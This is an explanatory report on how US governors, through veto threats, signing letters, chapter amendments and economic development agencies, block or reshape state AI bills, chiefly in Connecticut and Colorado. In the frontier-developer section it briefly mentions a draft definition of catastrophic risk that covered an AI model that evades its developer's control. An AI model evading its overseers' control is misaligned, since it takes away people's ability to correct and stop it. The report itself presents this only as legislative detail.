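# How Governors and Economic Development Agencies Block or Reshape State AI Laws

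## How a governor can stop or change an AI bill

In the United States, a bill becomes state law when the legislature passes it and the governor either signs it or lets the veto deadline pass. Most of the country's binding rules on artificial intelligence are made this way because Congress has not passed a general AI law. Governors therefore decide much of what AI companies must do. Since 2024, several have vetoed AI bills, threatened to veto them, or signed them only after legislators agreed to changes, often arguing that a strict law would send jobs and investment to another state.

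### Why most AI law is state law

States do not need Washington's permission to legislate on employment, consumer protection or public safety. Congress can override state laws, a power called federal preemption, but it has to pass a statute first, and on AI it has not done so. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, recounts that Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and then dropped it. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". He also threatened in the order to withhold broadband money and other grants from states with AI laws. Six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding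 money under the order, and states had introduced more AI bills than the year before. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, reported that nearly every state whose legislature met in 2026 took up at least one AI bill.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies have since agreed to hire outside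 auditors by 31 December. A company that misses that date breaks no law. Three bills in Congress would let a federal regulator block dangerous models. None has passed, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that none would preempt stronger state laws.

People disagree about whether states should keep regulating AI. At a December 2026 panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, argued that states can test approaches for Congress to build on. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but opposed a proposed three-year preemption clause because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, replied that conflicting rules are costly. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages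 while restricting the personal information they need to do so, and Schruers expects small businesses to be hurt most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center also wanted a federal law, but one that matches the strongest state protections. Governors who reject AI bills often make Schruers's argument about conflicting rules.

### Three families of AI law

A high-risk AI law covers AI used in consequential decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, a flat or medical treatment. Colorado's SB 205, signed in 2024, is the standard example. Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called it the nation's first comprehensive AI statute. These laws reach well beyond the AI industry because they impose duties on the banks, landlords and others that use such systems, as well as on the companies that build them.

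A frontier AI law covers the developers of the most powerful general models and aims to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack or a large-scale hack. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is one example. CSIS compared six state bills of this type and found that all of them call for the developer to write a safety framework, publish it (sometimes with redactions), assess the model's dangerous capabilities, and take measures to reduce the risk. The bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

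The California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are large frontier developers and bear the heaviest duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws apply the revenue test only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold is therefore a frontier developer with lighter duties, while a bank that earns billions but only uses another company's model is not a frontier developer. CSIS traces the idea of a computing threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

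The last group of laws is narrower and covers work and children's chatbots. California's SB 947, which the legislature passed in 2026, would forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relies primarily on such a system would need a human to corroborate its output and would have to notify the worker (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Chatbot bills are more numerous, with nearly 100 introduced across the states in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

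### The governor's tools

A **veto** sends the bill back with the governor's objections, and existing law stands unless the legislature overrides the veto. In Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia, California, New York and Illinois, the six states whose AI bills matter most to this report, a governor can strike single items only from spending bills. A governor who objects to just the liability clause of an AI bill therefore cannot veto that clause alone.

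A **veto threat** is a governor's statement, before the final vote, that they will veto a bill if it passes. No constitution mentions it, and it takes very little effort. According to Richards, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, told reporters in May 2024 that he would veto a broad AI bill, and the state's House of Representatives never took it up. A successful threat also leaves less of a record than a veto, because the governor need not write out objections and legislators need not take a recorded vote on an override.

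A governor can attach a **signing letter** to a signed bill to state reservations or ask for something further. Micheli (2025), in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages*, explains that California's constitution provides only for veto messages, so signing letters are not binding, but that agencies and the legislature generally follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom issued 24 in 2025, including one with SB 53. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, used one in 2024 to voice worries about the bill he was signing, and Richards thought it "sounded more like a veto".

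New York has its own method, the **chapter amendment**. The governor signs the bill as passed in return for legislative leaders' promise to pass agreed changes soon afterwards. These range from technical fixes to provisions that seriously weaken the law. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported in 2025 that Governor Kathy Hochul had used chapter amendments on roughly one in seven bills, more than any predecessor. The RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, was later changed this way too. No rule requires the legislature to pass the agreed changes, but MultiState knew of no legislature that had broken such an agreement.

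The New York governor also controls when a bill is delivered. The legislature nominally sends bills to the governor, but in practice the governor requests them, as Reinvent Albany's *The Bill Passed* explains. The constitutional deadline to sign or veto a bill starts running only on delivery. Legislators passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, and Hochul waited until 22 December to call for the bill and veto it. A six-month delay gives companies time to lobby and can make a sponsor anxious.

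The Illinois constitution lets the governor return a bill with specific recommendations for change, according to 50 Constitutions' *Veto Procedure*. A simple majority of the members elected to each house can accept them, and the bill becomes law once the governor certifies that the new text conforms to the recommendations. Virginia's governor can also send a bill back with proposed amendments.

Governors can also call a **special session**, which brings legislators back to the capitol after the regular session has ended. The *Constitution of Virginia*, published by Virginia LIS, lets the governor do so whenever, in the governor's opinion, the interest of the state requires it. For AI, governors mainly use special sessions to reopen laws they have signed before those laws take effect, though legislators still decide what to pass.

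A governor can also issue an **executive order**, which needs no vote. It can direct state agencies to study a risk, change what the state buys, or write rules under powers they already have. Its effect on private companies therefore depends on what earlier statutes allow those agencies to do, and a later governor can revoke the order.

### Deadlines and overrides

Each state constitution limits how long a governor may consider a bill and sets the vote needed to override a veto. The deadlines below come from the constitutional texts and LegiScan's *Governor Deadlines & Effective Dates*. The override votes come from the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Inside the Legislative Process*, except for Connecticut's, which comes from the state constitution in 50 Constitutions' *Of the Executive Department*. The constitution requires two-thirds of the members of each house, while the conference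 lists two-thirds of members present.

| State | Days to act during the session | Days to act after it ends | Vote needed in each house to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 12 | 30 (until 30 September in even years) | two-thirds of all members |
| Colorado | 10 | 30 | two-thirds of all members |
| Connecticut | 5 | 15 | two-thirds of all members |
| Illinois | 60 | 60 | three-fifths of all members |
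| New York | 10, from delivery | 30, from delivery | two-thirds of all members |
| Virginia | 7 | 30 | two-thirds of members present |

Legislatures rarely override vetoes. Governors issued 11,180 vetoes between 2010 and 2020, including vetoes of single spending items, and legislatures overrode 579 of them, or 5.2 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Veto overrides in state legislatures*. Overrides are rare partly because legislatures pass many bills in the last days of a session, and members have often left by the time the governor vetoes them. Connecticut and Virginia legislators automatically reconvene to reconsider vetoed bills, but many states have no such session.

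Party control also affects whether legislatures override vetoes. MultiState found that by June 2026 only nine states had overridden any veto in the 2025–2026 sessions. Overrides were concentrated in states where they were easy, such as Kentucky, where a bare majority suffices and Republican legislators face a Democratic governor. In practice, vetoes are final in Colorado, California, New York and Virginia. All four were among the ten states with the highest veto rates, and none overrode a veto. In each, the same party held the governorship and both chambers, and legislators who support an AI bill may be unwilling to embarrass a governor of their own party by overriding a veto.

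### Economic development agencies

An economic development agency is a state department that works to attract and keep employers. It gives out grants, loans and tax credits, helps with sites and permits, and recruits companies that are choosing between states. Connecticut has the Department of Economic and Community Development (DECD), New York has Empire State Development, and California has the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development. The governor typically picks the agency's head, who speaks for the administration and has good reason to support its positions.

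An economic development agency can influence a bill in several ways. Its officials can testify at committee hearings, as Connecticut's did on that state's AI bills, and legislators will read the testimony as a hint of what the governor thinks. The agency also advises the governor privately before a decision to sign or veto. This is probably its most important channel and certainly the hardest to study, because the advice seldom becomes public. The agency may also have to run programs that a bill creates, such as a training scheme or a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies test products under relaxed rules, which gives it a reason to comment on the bill's drafting and cost.

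The economic development agency has no veto of its own. No step in passing a bill requires its consent, and its objections cannot stop a bill unless the governor adopts them. Those objections may be one-sided, because the agency can count and announce the jobs and investments it attracts, but the harms an AI law prevents never appear in its figures. Its advice may still be right, but a governor who hears mainly from the agency will hear more about the law's costs than its benefits.

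### Why a threat is often enough

In political science, a veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a bill or force it to change. George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that fewer changes can pass when more actors must agree to them and when those actors' preferences are further apart. An AI bill must get through committees and two chambers before it reaches the governor, who acts last and can see exactly what the others have agreed on.

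Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a study of American presidents, treats the veto as a move in a negotiation, and the same reasoning fits governors. Suppose the strictness of AI law is measured on a scale where current law is at 0, the governor's ideal is 4 and the legislature's is 10, and each side prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. The governor will sign any bill up to 8, because 8 is as far from 4 as current law is. A bill at 10 would be vetoed, leaving current law in place. A legislature that knows this sends a bill at 8, and the governor signs it. The bill is weaker than the legislature wanted purely because a veto was possible.

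In this account, disagreement alone leads legislators to trim bills. Vetoes require something more, most likely a legislature that misjudges the governor. Suppose legislators cannot tell whether the governor's ideal is 4 or 3. If it is 3, the governor will sign nothing above 6. A bill at 6 is safe but leaves legislators 4 steps short of what they want. A bill at 8 leaves them 2 steps short if the governor signs it and 10 short after a veto. If they weigh losses in proportion to distance, they do better with the bill at 8 whenever they think the chance that the governor's ideal is 4 is above 75 percent. At 80 percent, the expected shortfall is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, compared with 4 for the safe bill. They will send the bill at 8, and one time in five the governor will veto it.

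A governor who threatens a veto is trying to change that estimate. Legislators have to guess how much to discount the threat, because a governor whose ideal really is 4 would rather receive a bill at 6 than one at 8, and so gains by sounding tougher than they are.

If an executive order moves current law from 0 to 2, a governor whose ideal is 4 has less to gain from a bill and will refuse anything above 6. If current law stays at 0, an economic development agency that persuades the governor to move from 4 to 3 lowers the highest bill the governor will accept from 8 to 6, twice the distance that the governor moved. Whether the legislature can override a veto depends on the legislator whose vote would complete the two-thirds majority. With current law at 0, if that legislator's ideal is 5, the legislature can enact its own ideal of 10 over a veto. If that legislator's ideal is 3, an override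 can't pass any bill above 6, and a governor at 4 would have signed a bill that passed within that limit anyway.

A legislature may also pass a bill expecting a veto because it wants a public fight that shows voters who blocked the bill. The model also simplifies a good deal, since real AI bills differ in whom they cover, who can sue and when they take effect, and a governor may trade one of these for another. It doesn't easily explain why Colorado and California had the two highest veto rates in the country in MultiState's figures, even though legislators and governors there share a party and talk constantly. One plausible reason is that legislators there send up many bills that nobody has negotiated with the governor's office. The big AI bills tend to get more of the governor's attention, and much of the bargaining over them happens before the final vote or, in New York, after it.

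## Connecticut: two bills stopped by veto threats, a third signed

Connecticut's legislature considered a broad AI bill in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Governor Ned Lamont stopped the first two by threatening to veto them. Both passed the state Senate, but the House of Representatives never voted on them. He signed the third. The dispute was among Democrats, who held the governorship and controlled both chambers. The bills' author, Senator James Maroney, had the backing of the Senate's Democratic leaders, who numbered the first two bills SB 2 to mark them as priorities.

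### 2024: a threat the day before the session ended

Maroney co-chairs the General Law Committee, which handles consumer protection, and led the effort to pass the state's 2022 data privacy law. In 2023 the legislature set up a working group of legislators, industry representatives and academics to recommend rules for AI. According to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), published by the state's business association, CBIA, the group agreed on measures against deepfakes and on training for workers, but not on rules for private companies that develop or use AI. Maroney included such rules in the first seven sections of his bill anyway, and they drew most of the opposition.

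Those sections would have made SB 2 a high-risk AI law. They covered any system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, including decisions about insurance, sentencing and parole. Companies that build these systems (developers) or use them (deployers) would have had a duty to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The committee's text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defined algorithmic discrimination as a condition in which an AI system materially increases the risk of "unjustified" differential treatment or impact on grounds such as age, color or disability. Because the definition included impact, a company could have broken the law without meaning to discriminate. The attorney general could have enforced the law, with 60 days for the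 company to fix the problem.

DECD, the state's economic development agency, opposed the bill at a public hearing, warning that some of the rules could hinder early-stage businesses (Lazzaro 2024, *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out*). The business association took much the same position, supporting the training programs but objecting to the first seven sections. Microsoft and IBM favored the bill, and Maroney said Google had moved from opposed to neutral. The Consumer Technology Association, whose members are mostly small and mid-sized companies, remained opposed. This split between large and smaller companies fits DECD's argument, since a large company can spread the cost of compliance staff over far more customers than a start-up can.

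The Senate passed SB 2 on 24 April by 24 votes to 12, along party lines. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* describes the vote as an unusually public break with the governor, two days after a proposed compromise failed to satisfy him. House Speaker Matt Ritter, also a Democrat, had already warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call a vote unless Maroney dealt with the administration's concerns about the first seven sections. Maroney had narrowed those sections, but not enough to satisfy the administration. Lamont disliked making explicit veto threats, and Ritter could have spared him from making one by letting the bill expire without a vote. Instead, after the Senate vote, Ritter asked for the threat. "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill,'" he said.

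Lamont did so on 7 May, the day before the session ended. He told reporters that he did not want each of the 50 states to write its own rules, or Connecticut to go first, and that governors should act together if Washington would not. He also feared that a law that was too burdensome would drive AI start-ups away: "They'll be in Georgia or Texas." Ritter did not call the bill for a vote, and it died the next day, the same week Colorado's legislature passed a nearly identical one.

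The 24 votes for SB 2 were exactly two-thirds of the Senate's 36 members, enough to override a veto in that chamber. The margin didn't help Maroney, because legislators can override a veto only after both chambers have passed a bill, and Lamont's threat stopped SB 2 before the House voted. By insisting that Lamont threaten the veto openly, Ritter showed the bill's supporters that the governor was responsible for its defeat.

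### 2025: the commissioner testifies from India

Maroney brought SB 2 back in 2025. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025), the committee's version would have required developers to give deployers documents describing a system's training data, its known limitations and how they had tested it for discrimination. A developer that learned its system had caused algorithmic discrimination against at least 1,000 consumers, or probably had, would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Deployers would have needed a risk management program, an impact assessment before using a system and after any substantial change to it, and a yearly check for discrimination. The bill also covered "integrators", companies that build someone else's high-risk system into their own product.

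The bill also gave businesses several protections. Courts would have presumed that a company took reasonable care if it followed the bill's specific requirements, unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Only the attorney general could have enforced these rules, and companies would have had a one-year grace period to correct violations. The definition of algorithmic discrimination changed from "unjustified" treatment or impact in the 2024 text to "unlawful", so companies would have been liable only for outcomes that other laws already prohibited.

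DECD's commissioner, Dan O'Keefe, opposed the regulatory half of the bill at a hearing on 26 February 2025. O'Keefe, a former technology investor, was also Lamont's chief innovation officer. He testified by video from a trade mission in Bengaluru, and CT Mirror described his warning as forceful. "We're too early here," he said. He did not see why a state with 1 percent of the US population should be the first in its region, and the second in the country after Colorado, to set rules for AI. He predicted a "chilling effect" on the economy just as Connecticut was emerging from years of fiscal crisis and slow growth.

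O'Keefe went further in his written testimony, which the Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee summarized in its *Joint Favorable Report* (2025). He gave historical examples of economies damaged by attempts to ban a technology, called the bill's anti-discrimination provisions unnecessary, and feared that companies would leave the state rather than comply. If the federal government did not act, he wanted Connecticut to work with its neighbors. The comparison with bans was weak, because the high-risk sections would not have banned any kind of AI system. The summary contains no estimate of how many jobs or companies the state might lose.

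The argument about companies leaving has another weakness. The bill defined a developer as anyone "doing business in the state" who develops or substantially modifies an AI system, so a start-up that moved to Texas would still have had to comply if it kept its Connecticut customers. O'Keefe's point about size is stronger. A national company might decide that 1 percent of the market was not worth a separate compliance program and stop offering a product in Connecticut. O'Keefe also worried about the message the law would send, and a reputation for strictness might well deter founders from starting companies in the state, even if their legal duties would be the same wherever they located.

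State agencies disagreed about whether existing law was enough. The Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, which enforces Connecticut's anti-discrimination laws, strongly supported SB 2. Its director, Tanya Hughes, argued that AI systems learn from data shaped by past discrimination and need consistent oversight. Other officials sided with O'Keefe on particular sections. The chief data officer called the sandbox provisions "overly prescriptive", and the administrative services commissioner objected to the reporting work the bill would give state agencies.

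Several of these officials pointed to the governor's own bill, SB 1249. According to LegiPlex (2025), it would have directed DECD to plan a regulatory sandbox and the chief data officer to look for state data that could be useful to AI developers, and it would have created an investment fund for AI and quantum companies. O'Keefe opposed sections 1 to 10 of Maroney's SB 2, which regulated companies, but supported the aims of sections 11 to 27, which promoted the industry as SB 1249 did. CBIA's *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills* quotes him as saying the state should be "strengthening existing regulations, not creating new ones."

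Supporters of the bill answered the claim that it was too early. Senator Martin Looney, who leads the Senate, argued that Donald Trump's election had made federal action impossible for four years, which left the matter to the states. O'Keefe did not dispute this. Maroney saw the bill as urgent because banks, landlords and employers were already using algorithms, some of which could discriminate, to screen applicants. Representative Roland Lemar, the committee's other chair, mentioned academic research suggesting that rules work best when governments write them at the start of an industrial revolution, before an industry is entrenched, and O'Keefe did not respond.

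Ritter agreed with the administration that Colorado alone was not a critical mass of states, saying "Colorado's not enough." In 2024 the objection had been that Connecticut would be the first state to act, but now it was that only one other state had. A governor can reasonably want other states to act too, particularly as Colorado's own governor was already seeking changes to its law. But if every small state waits for several others, none will act, and the administration had not yet produced a regional agreement for Connecticut to join.

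### What the Senate cut, and why the House still did not vote

The Judiciary Committee approved SB 2 in May by 28 votes to 11, and Maroney then rewrote it with Republican senators. On 14 May the Senate passed the new version, which CT Mirror (2025) called a late-night deal, by 32 votes to 4, with all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans in favor. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025), the amended bill dropped the duty of care, the duties on developers and integrators, the rules for general-purpose AI models and the labels for AI-generated content. Deployers no longer needed risk management programs or impact assessments.

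The cuts closely followed the objections. Removing the duty of care and all mention of algorithmic discrimination addressed O'Keefe's complaint that the bill duplicated existing law. It also reduced the risk of litigation, one reason Senator Paul Cicarella, the committee's senior Republican senator, gave for supporting the new version. Trinity Health, which owns six hospitals in the region, had complained that SB 2 reached practically every use of AI in health care, and the Senate exempted hospitals, doctors and health insurers covered by federal health privacy law. The list of consequential decisions also no longer included insurance, which O'Keefe had named among the Connecticut industries that already used AI widely.

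The amendment also lightened DECD's workload. The committee's version would have had the department run a sandbox, set up a secure computing cluster for sharing health data, hold an AI symposium, plan a technology transfer program and build a computer model to simulate the effects of public policies. The Senate's version would have had it only plan a sandbox, as the governor's bill did, and hire an outside group to plan an "AI safety institute", which would have set standards for applying AI safely and provided data and tools for testing it. The bill gave the institute no power to hold back a dangerous AI model.

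The bill kept some rights for individuals. Deployers would have had to tell people before using a high-risk system to make a decision about their education, job, loan, housing, legal services or government services. Anyone who received an unfavorable decision would have been entitled to the main reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data and, if the data had been wrong, an appeal to a human where technically feasible. The attorney general would have enforced these rules. Senator Gary Winfield, a member of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus, voted for the bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it" without the provision on algorithmic discrimination.

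Maroney hoped the changes would be enough to avoid a veto but was not sure. Hours before the vote, Lamont still worried about a "patchwork quilt" of state rules, with Connecticut's probably stricter and broader than most. SB 2 reached the House calendar on 16 May, and the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2025) has no later entry. Lamont had threatened a veto again, and the House declined to vote.

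The bill's 32 Senate votes were well above the 24 needed to override a veto, but they did not change the outcome in the House. This suggests that Ritter and his members were unwilling to fight a governor of their own party over the bill. Lamont's objection also went beyond the duty of care, since he still would not accept the bill when it mostly required companies to give notices and explanations.

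### 2026: the deal on SB 5

Maroney had a new ally in the 2026 session, Attorney General William Tong, who joined him at a press conference in its first days and backed many of the ideas in his bill, now numbered SB 5. Lamont had also become more interested in regulation, at least where children were concerned. The bills he requested, on children's use of social media and AI chatbots and on a regulatory sandbox, overlapped with Maroney's.

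SB 5 combined rules on several separate uses of AI and did not revive the high-risk framework. Some of the rules were strict in the version the committee approved in March. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) describes that version's ban on offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in romantic conversation. Parents could have sued for actual and punitive damages, and the attorney general could have sought up to $25,000 per violation. Another section would have stopped the state, as an employer, from using AI to take over the duties of unionized workers during their contract.

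In March, the technology trade group CCIA (2026) complained that vague definitions, including those of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", would extend the bill to customer service chat functions, workplace software and educational platforms. This is hard to accept for the two developer terms, since the committee's text applied them only to companies that train models above a set level of computing power. The complaint was more plausible for companion chatbots, because the committee's definition covered almost any AI model that simulates human conversation, apart from some business and productivity tools.

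In April, Maroney replaced the bill's whole text with an amendment that reflected his agreement with Lamont. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) of the final version shows that the amendment dropped the union protections and added the rules on minors' use of social media. It also added a review of state data for AI uses that closely matches the one in Lamont's 2025 bill. CT Mirror (2026) saw the merger as a sign that Lamont was now willing to let his own proposals pass or fail with Maroney's. The Senate passed the amended bill 32 to 4 on 21 April, and the House passed it 131 to 17 on 1 May. Several House Republicans supported it, saying the changes had addressed many of their worries about small businesses.

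Lamont received the bill on 14 May and signed it on 27 May, according to the official record, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2026). It is now Public Act 26-15. *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, instead gives the signing date as 29 May. Lamont held a public ceremony on 2 June.

### What SB 5 requires

An employer that uses an automated tool as a substantial factor in hiring, promoting, disciplining or dismissing someone will have to notify that person in writing before the decision. The notice must give the tool's name and purpose and explain what personal data it uses, where the data come from and how the tool assesses them. The duty applies to tools that employers deploy from 1 October 2027. Developers must give employers the information they need to write these notices, and both may withhold trade secrets if they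 disclose that they are doing so.

Employers do not have to test the tool for bias or explain an unfavorable decision, but Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that they have an incentive to test. Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) amends the state's employment discrimination statute so that an employer cannot cite its use of an automated tool as a defense. Courts may also consider the quality and results of any anti-bias testing. This is close to O'Keefe's 2025 request to strengthen an existing rule instead of creating a new duty of care.

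From 1 January 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user, must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence and referring the user to help. They must remind users who might mistake the chatbot for a person that it is not one, every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. If they know or have reason to believe a user is under 18, they must take measures to prevent sexual or romantic interaction, encouragement of self-harm, and manipulative techniques such as simulating loneliness when a child tries to leave.

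The April amendment narrowed these rules by excluding video game characters, some educational tools and smart speakers, among others. It also removed the right to sue that the committee had proposed for parents, leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. Companies can now offer minors a chatbot capable of harmful conversation if they have preventive measures that meet industry standards. The amendment strengthened other parts by adding the detailed list of manipulative techniques and requiring companies to use evidence-based methods to detect users at risk, where the committee's version had asked for reasonable efforts.

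**Frontier developers.** SB 5 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who manage catastrophic risks and reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of such a risk. Large frontier developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel by 1 January 2027 and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

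This section became weaker in April. The committee's definition of catastrophic risk also covered a model that "evades" the control of its developer or user, but the final definition does not. An engineer who reports that a model is escaping its developer's control has this protection only if the danger also involves one of the listed weapons or crimes. The state's general whistleblower law still protects people who report suspected illegal conduct. The committee's version would also have required a large developer to investigate each report and immediately eliminate any danger it confirmed. The signed law requires only that the developer give the employee reasonable updates about any investigation and response.

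The maximum civil penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though the attorney general can also ask a court to order compliance. SB 5 does not require frontier developers to publish safety plans or report incidents to the state. It should help employees raise concerns, but it does little to ensure that anyone outside the company learns of a danger.

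DECD must consult other state agencies and plan a sandbox that would make Connecticut a competitive place to develop AI. It must also ask states that already run sandboxes whether a shared program is feasible. The April amendment added this requirement, which fits Lamont's long-standing preference for acting with other states. The department's recommendations are due by 1 January 2028, and the legislature would still have to pass any law needed to start the program.

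The law also creates a pilot program in the Department of Consumer Protection, open to up to five organizations, to test whether private third parties can check that companies comply with state laws on AI and data privacy. Employers that give notice of mass layoffs will have to tell the labor department whether the layoffs are related to AI. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) puts the attorney general's costs under the law at about $484,000 in the first budget year and $628,000 in the second.

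The table compares the four main texts on the points that caused most of the dispute.

| | SB 2, Senate version (2024) | SB 2, committee version (2025) | SB 2, Senate version (2025) | SB 5, as signed (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Risk management by companies | Risk management policy | Risk management program, impact assessments and annual reviews | None | None |
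| Decisions covered | Employment, education, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal and government services, criminal justice | Same, without criminal justice | Employment, education, lending, housing, legal and government services | Employment |
| General-purpose and frontier models | Rules for general-purpose systems | Documentation for deployers | None | Whistleblower protection |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, with 60 days to fix violations | Attorney general, after a one-year grace period | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an optional 60 days to fix employment violations until the end of 2027 |

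### What Lamont and Maroney conceded

Maroney gave up more of his original plan. He had already dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments in 2025, before he had an agreement with the governor. In 2026 he also gave up notices for decisions about loans, housing and education, along with the right to an explanation and an appeal, so SB 5 does not help a person in Connecticut whom an algorithm turns down for an apartment. The April amendment also removed the private lawsuits over chatbots and the strongest duties on frontier developers, although the record does not show which of these Lamont personally asked him to drop.

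Lamont conceded on timing and on whether a state should act alone. In 2024 he had wanted Connecticut to wait for the federal government or a group of governors. When he announced the new law, he said, "We can no longer wait for Washington, D.C." (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). He accepted new duties for employers and AI companies, and enforcement by an attorney general who had campaigned for the bill. In return he got a sandbox plan and his strict social media rules, which by default limit minors to one hour a day of personalized feeds. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the law as allowing private lawsuits over violations of those rules.

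The difference between the 2025 Senate bill and SB 5 is the best evidence of what Lamont was unwilling to sign. Both required notices and relied on the attorney general, but the 2025 bill covered six kinds of decision and gave people a right to reasons and an appeal. The comparison is imperfect because SB 5 also contained provisions Lamont wanted, and he may have accepted parts of it that he would have rejected on their own.

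Laws in other states, as well as the veto threats, led Maroney to change his approach. By 2026 at least eight other states, including New York and California, had passed rules for companion chatbots, and Connecticut could borrow other states' definitions of frontier developers. Lamont could no longer object that Connecticut would be going first on those subjects. Nearly all of the regulations that O'Keefe had opposed disappeared between February 2025 and May 2026. DECD also ended up with far fewer programs to run than Maroney had once offered it.

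## Colorado: signed with reservations, then replaced

Colorado's AI law began as a bill identical to Connecticut's. Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the state Senate majority leader, worked with James Maroney on a text that other states or Congress could copy. According to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, Lamont threatened to veto Connecticut's bill as Rodriguez's, SB 24-205, neared its final votes. Rodriguez chose to let Colorado go first rather than drop the bill. Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed it on 17 May 2024, with a letter explaining what he disliked about it. He signed its replacement on 14 May 2026.

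### What SB 24-205 required

SB 24-205 would have placed a duty of care on developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. From 1 February 2026, they would have had to take reasonable steps against any known or foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined such discrimination as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. Connecticut's committee text from the same spring used a broader term, "unjustified".

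Suppose a large property company bought software that scored people applying for apartments. The law, as summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required the software's developer to give the company the information it needed for an impact assessment, a written analysis of the system and its risks. The company would have had to complete that assessment, run a risk management program, check every year that the software was not discriminating, and tell applicants it was using the software. Anyone it turned down could have corrected wrong data and appealed, to a human if technically feasible. If the company discovered that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

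As in Connecticut's 2025 bill, courts would have presumed that a company taking these steps had used reasonable care. The law also gave a defense to companies that followed a recognized framework for managing AI risks and took specified measures to find and correct their own violations. Only the attorney general could enforce it. Banks and insurers counted as compliant if their own regulators had suitable rules on such systems, and the law included an exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 workers.

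The bill had critics on both sides. The attorney general's office testified that it contained too few guardrails. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that its enforcement was very weak and its small business exemption far too broad, but that it was "as good as I could hope for". The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, objected that the definition of AI could describe all software. It also complained that people could appeal any decision they disliked, because they would not know whether an algorithm had discriminated against them. That is true, but it is hard to see how else an appeal could work, since a rejected tenant cannot see other applicants' scores and so could not show discrimination at the outset.

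### The signing letter of 17 May 2024

Polis could easily have vetoed the bill. The legislature passed it on 8 May, the last day of the session, so he had 30 days to decide and the legislature would not have been in session to override him. An override would probably have failed anyway, because the House had passed the bill 41 to 22, three votes short of the 44 needed. The Senate had passed it 28 to 7, above the 24 needed there.

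Polis was under pressure to veto the bill. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked him to do so on 7 May, a day before the final vote, arguing that nobody had analyzed which gaps in existing law the bill was supposed to fill. The Colorado Technology Association wrote to him on 16 May that the lawmaking had been "rushed". Polis's administration had urged Rodriguez to turn the bill into a task force. Polis was sympathetic to the industry's case, having been a dot-com entrepreneur in the 1990s.

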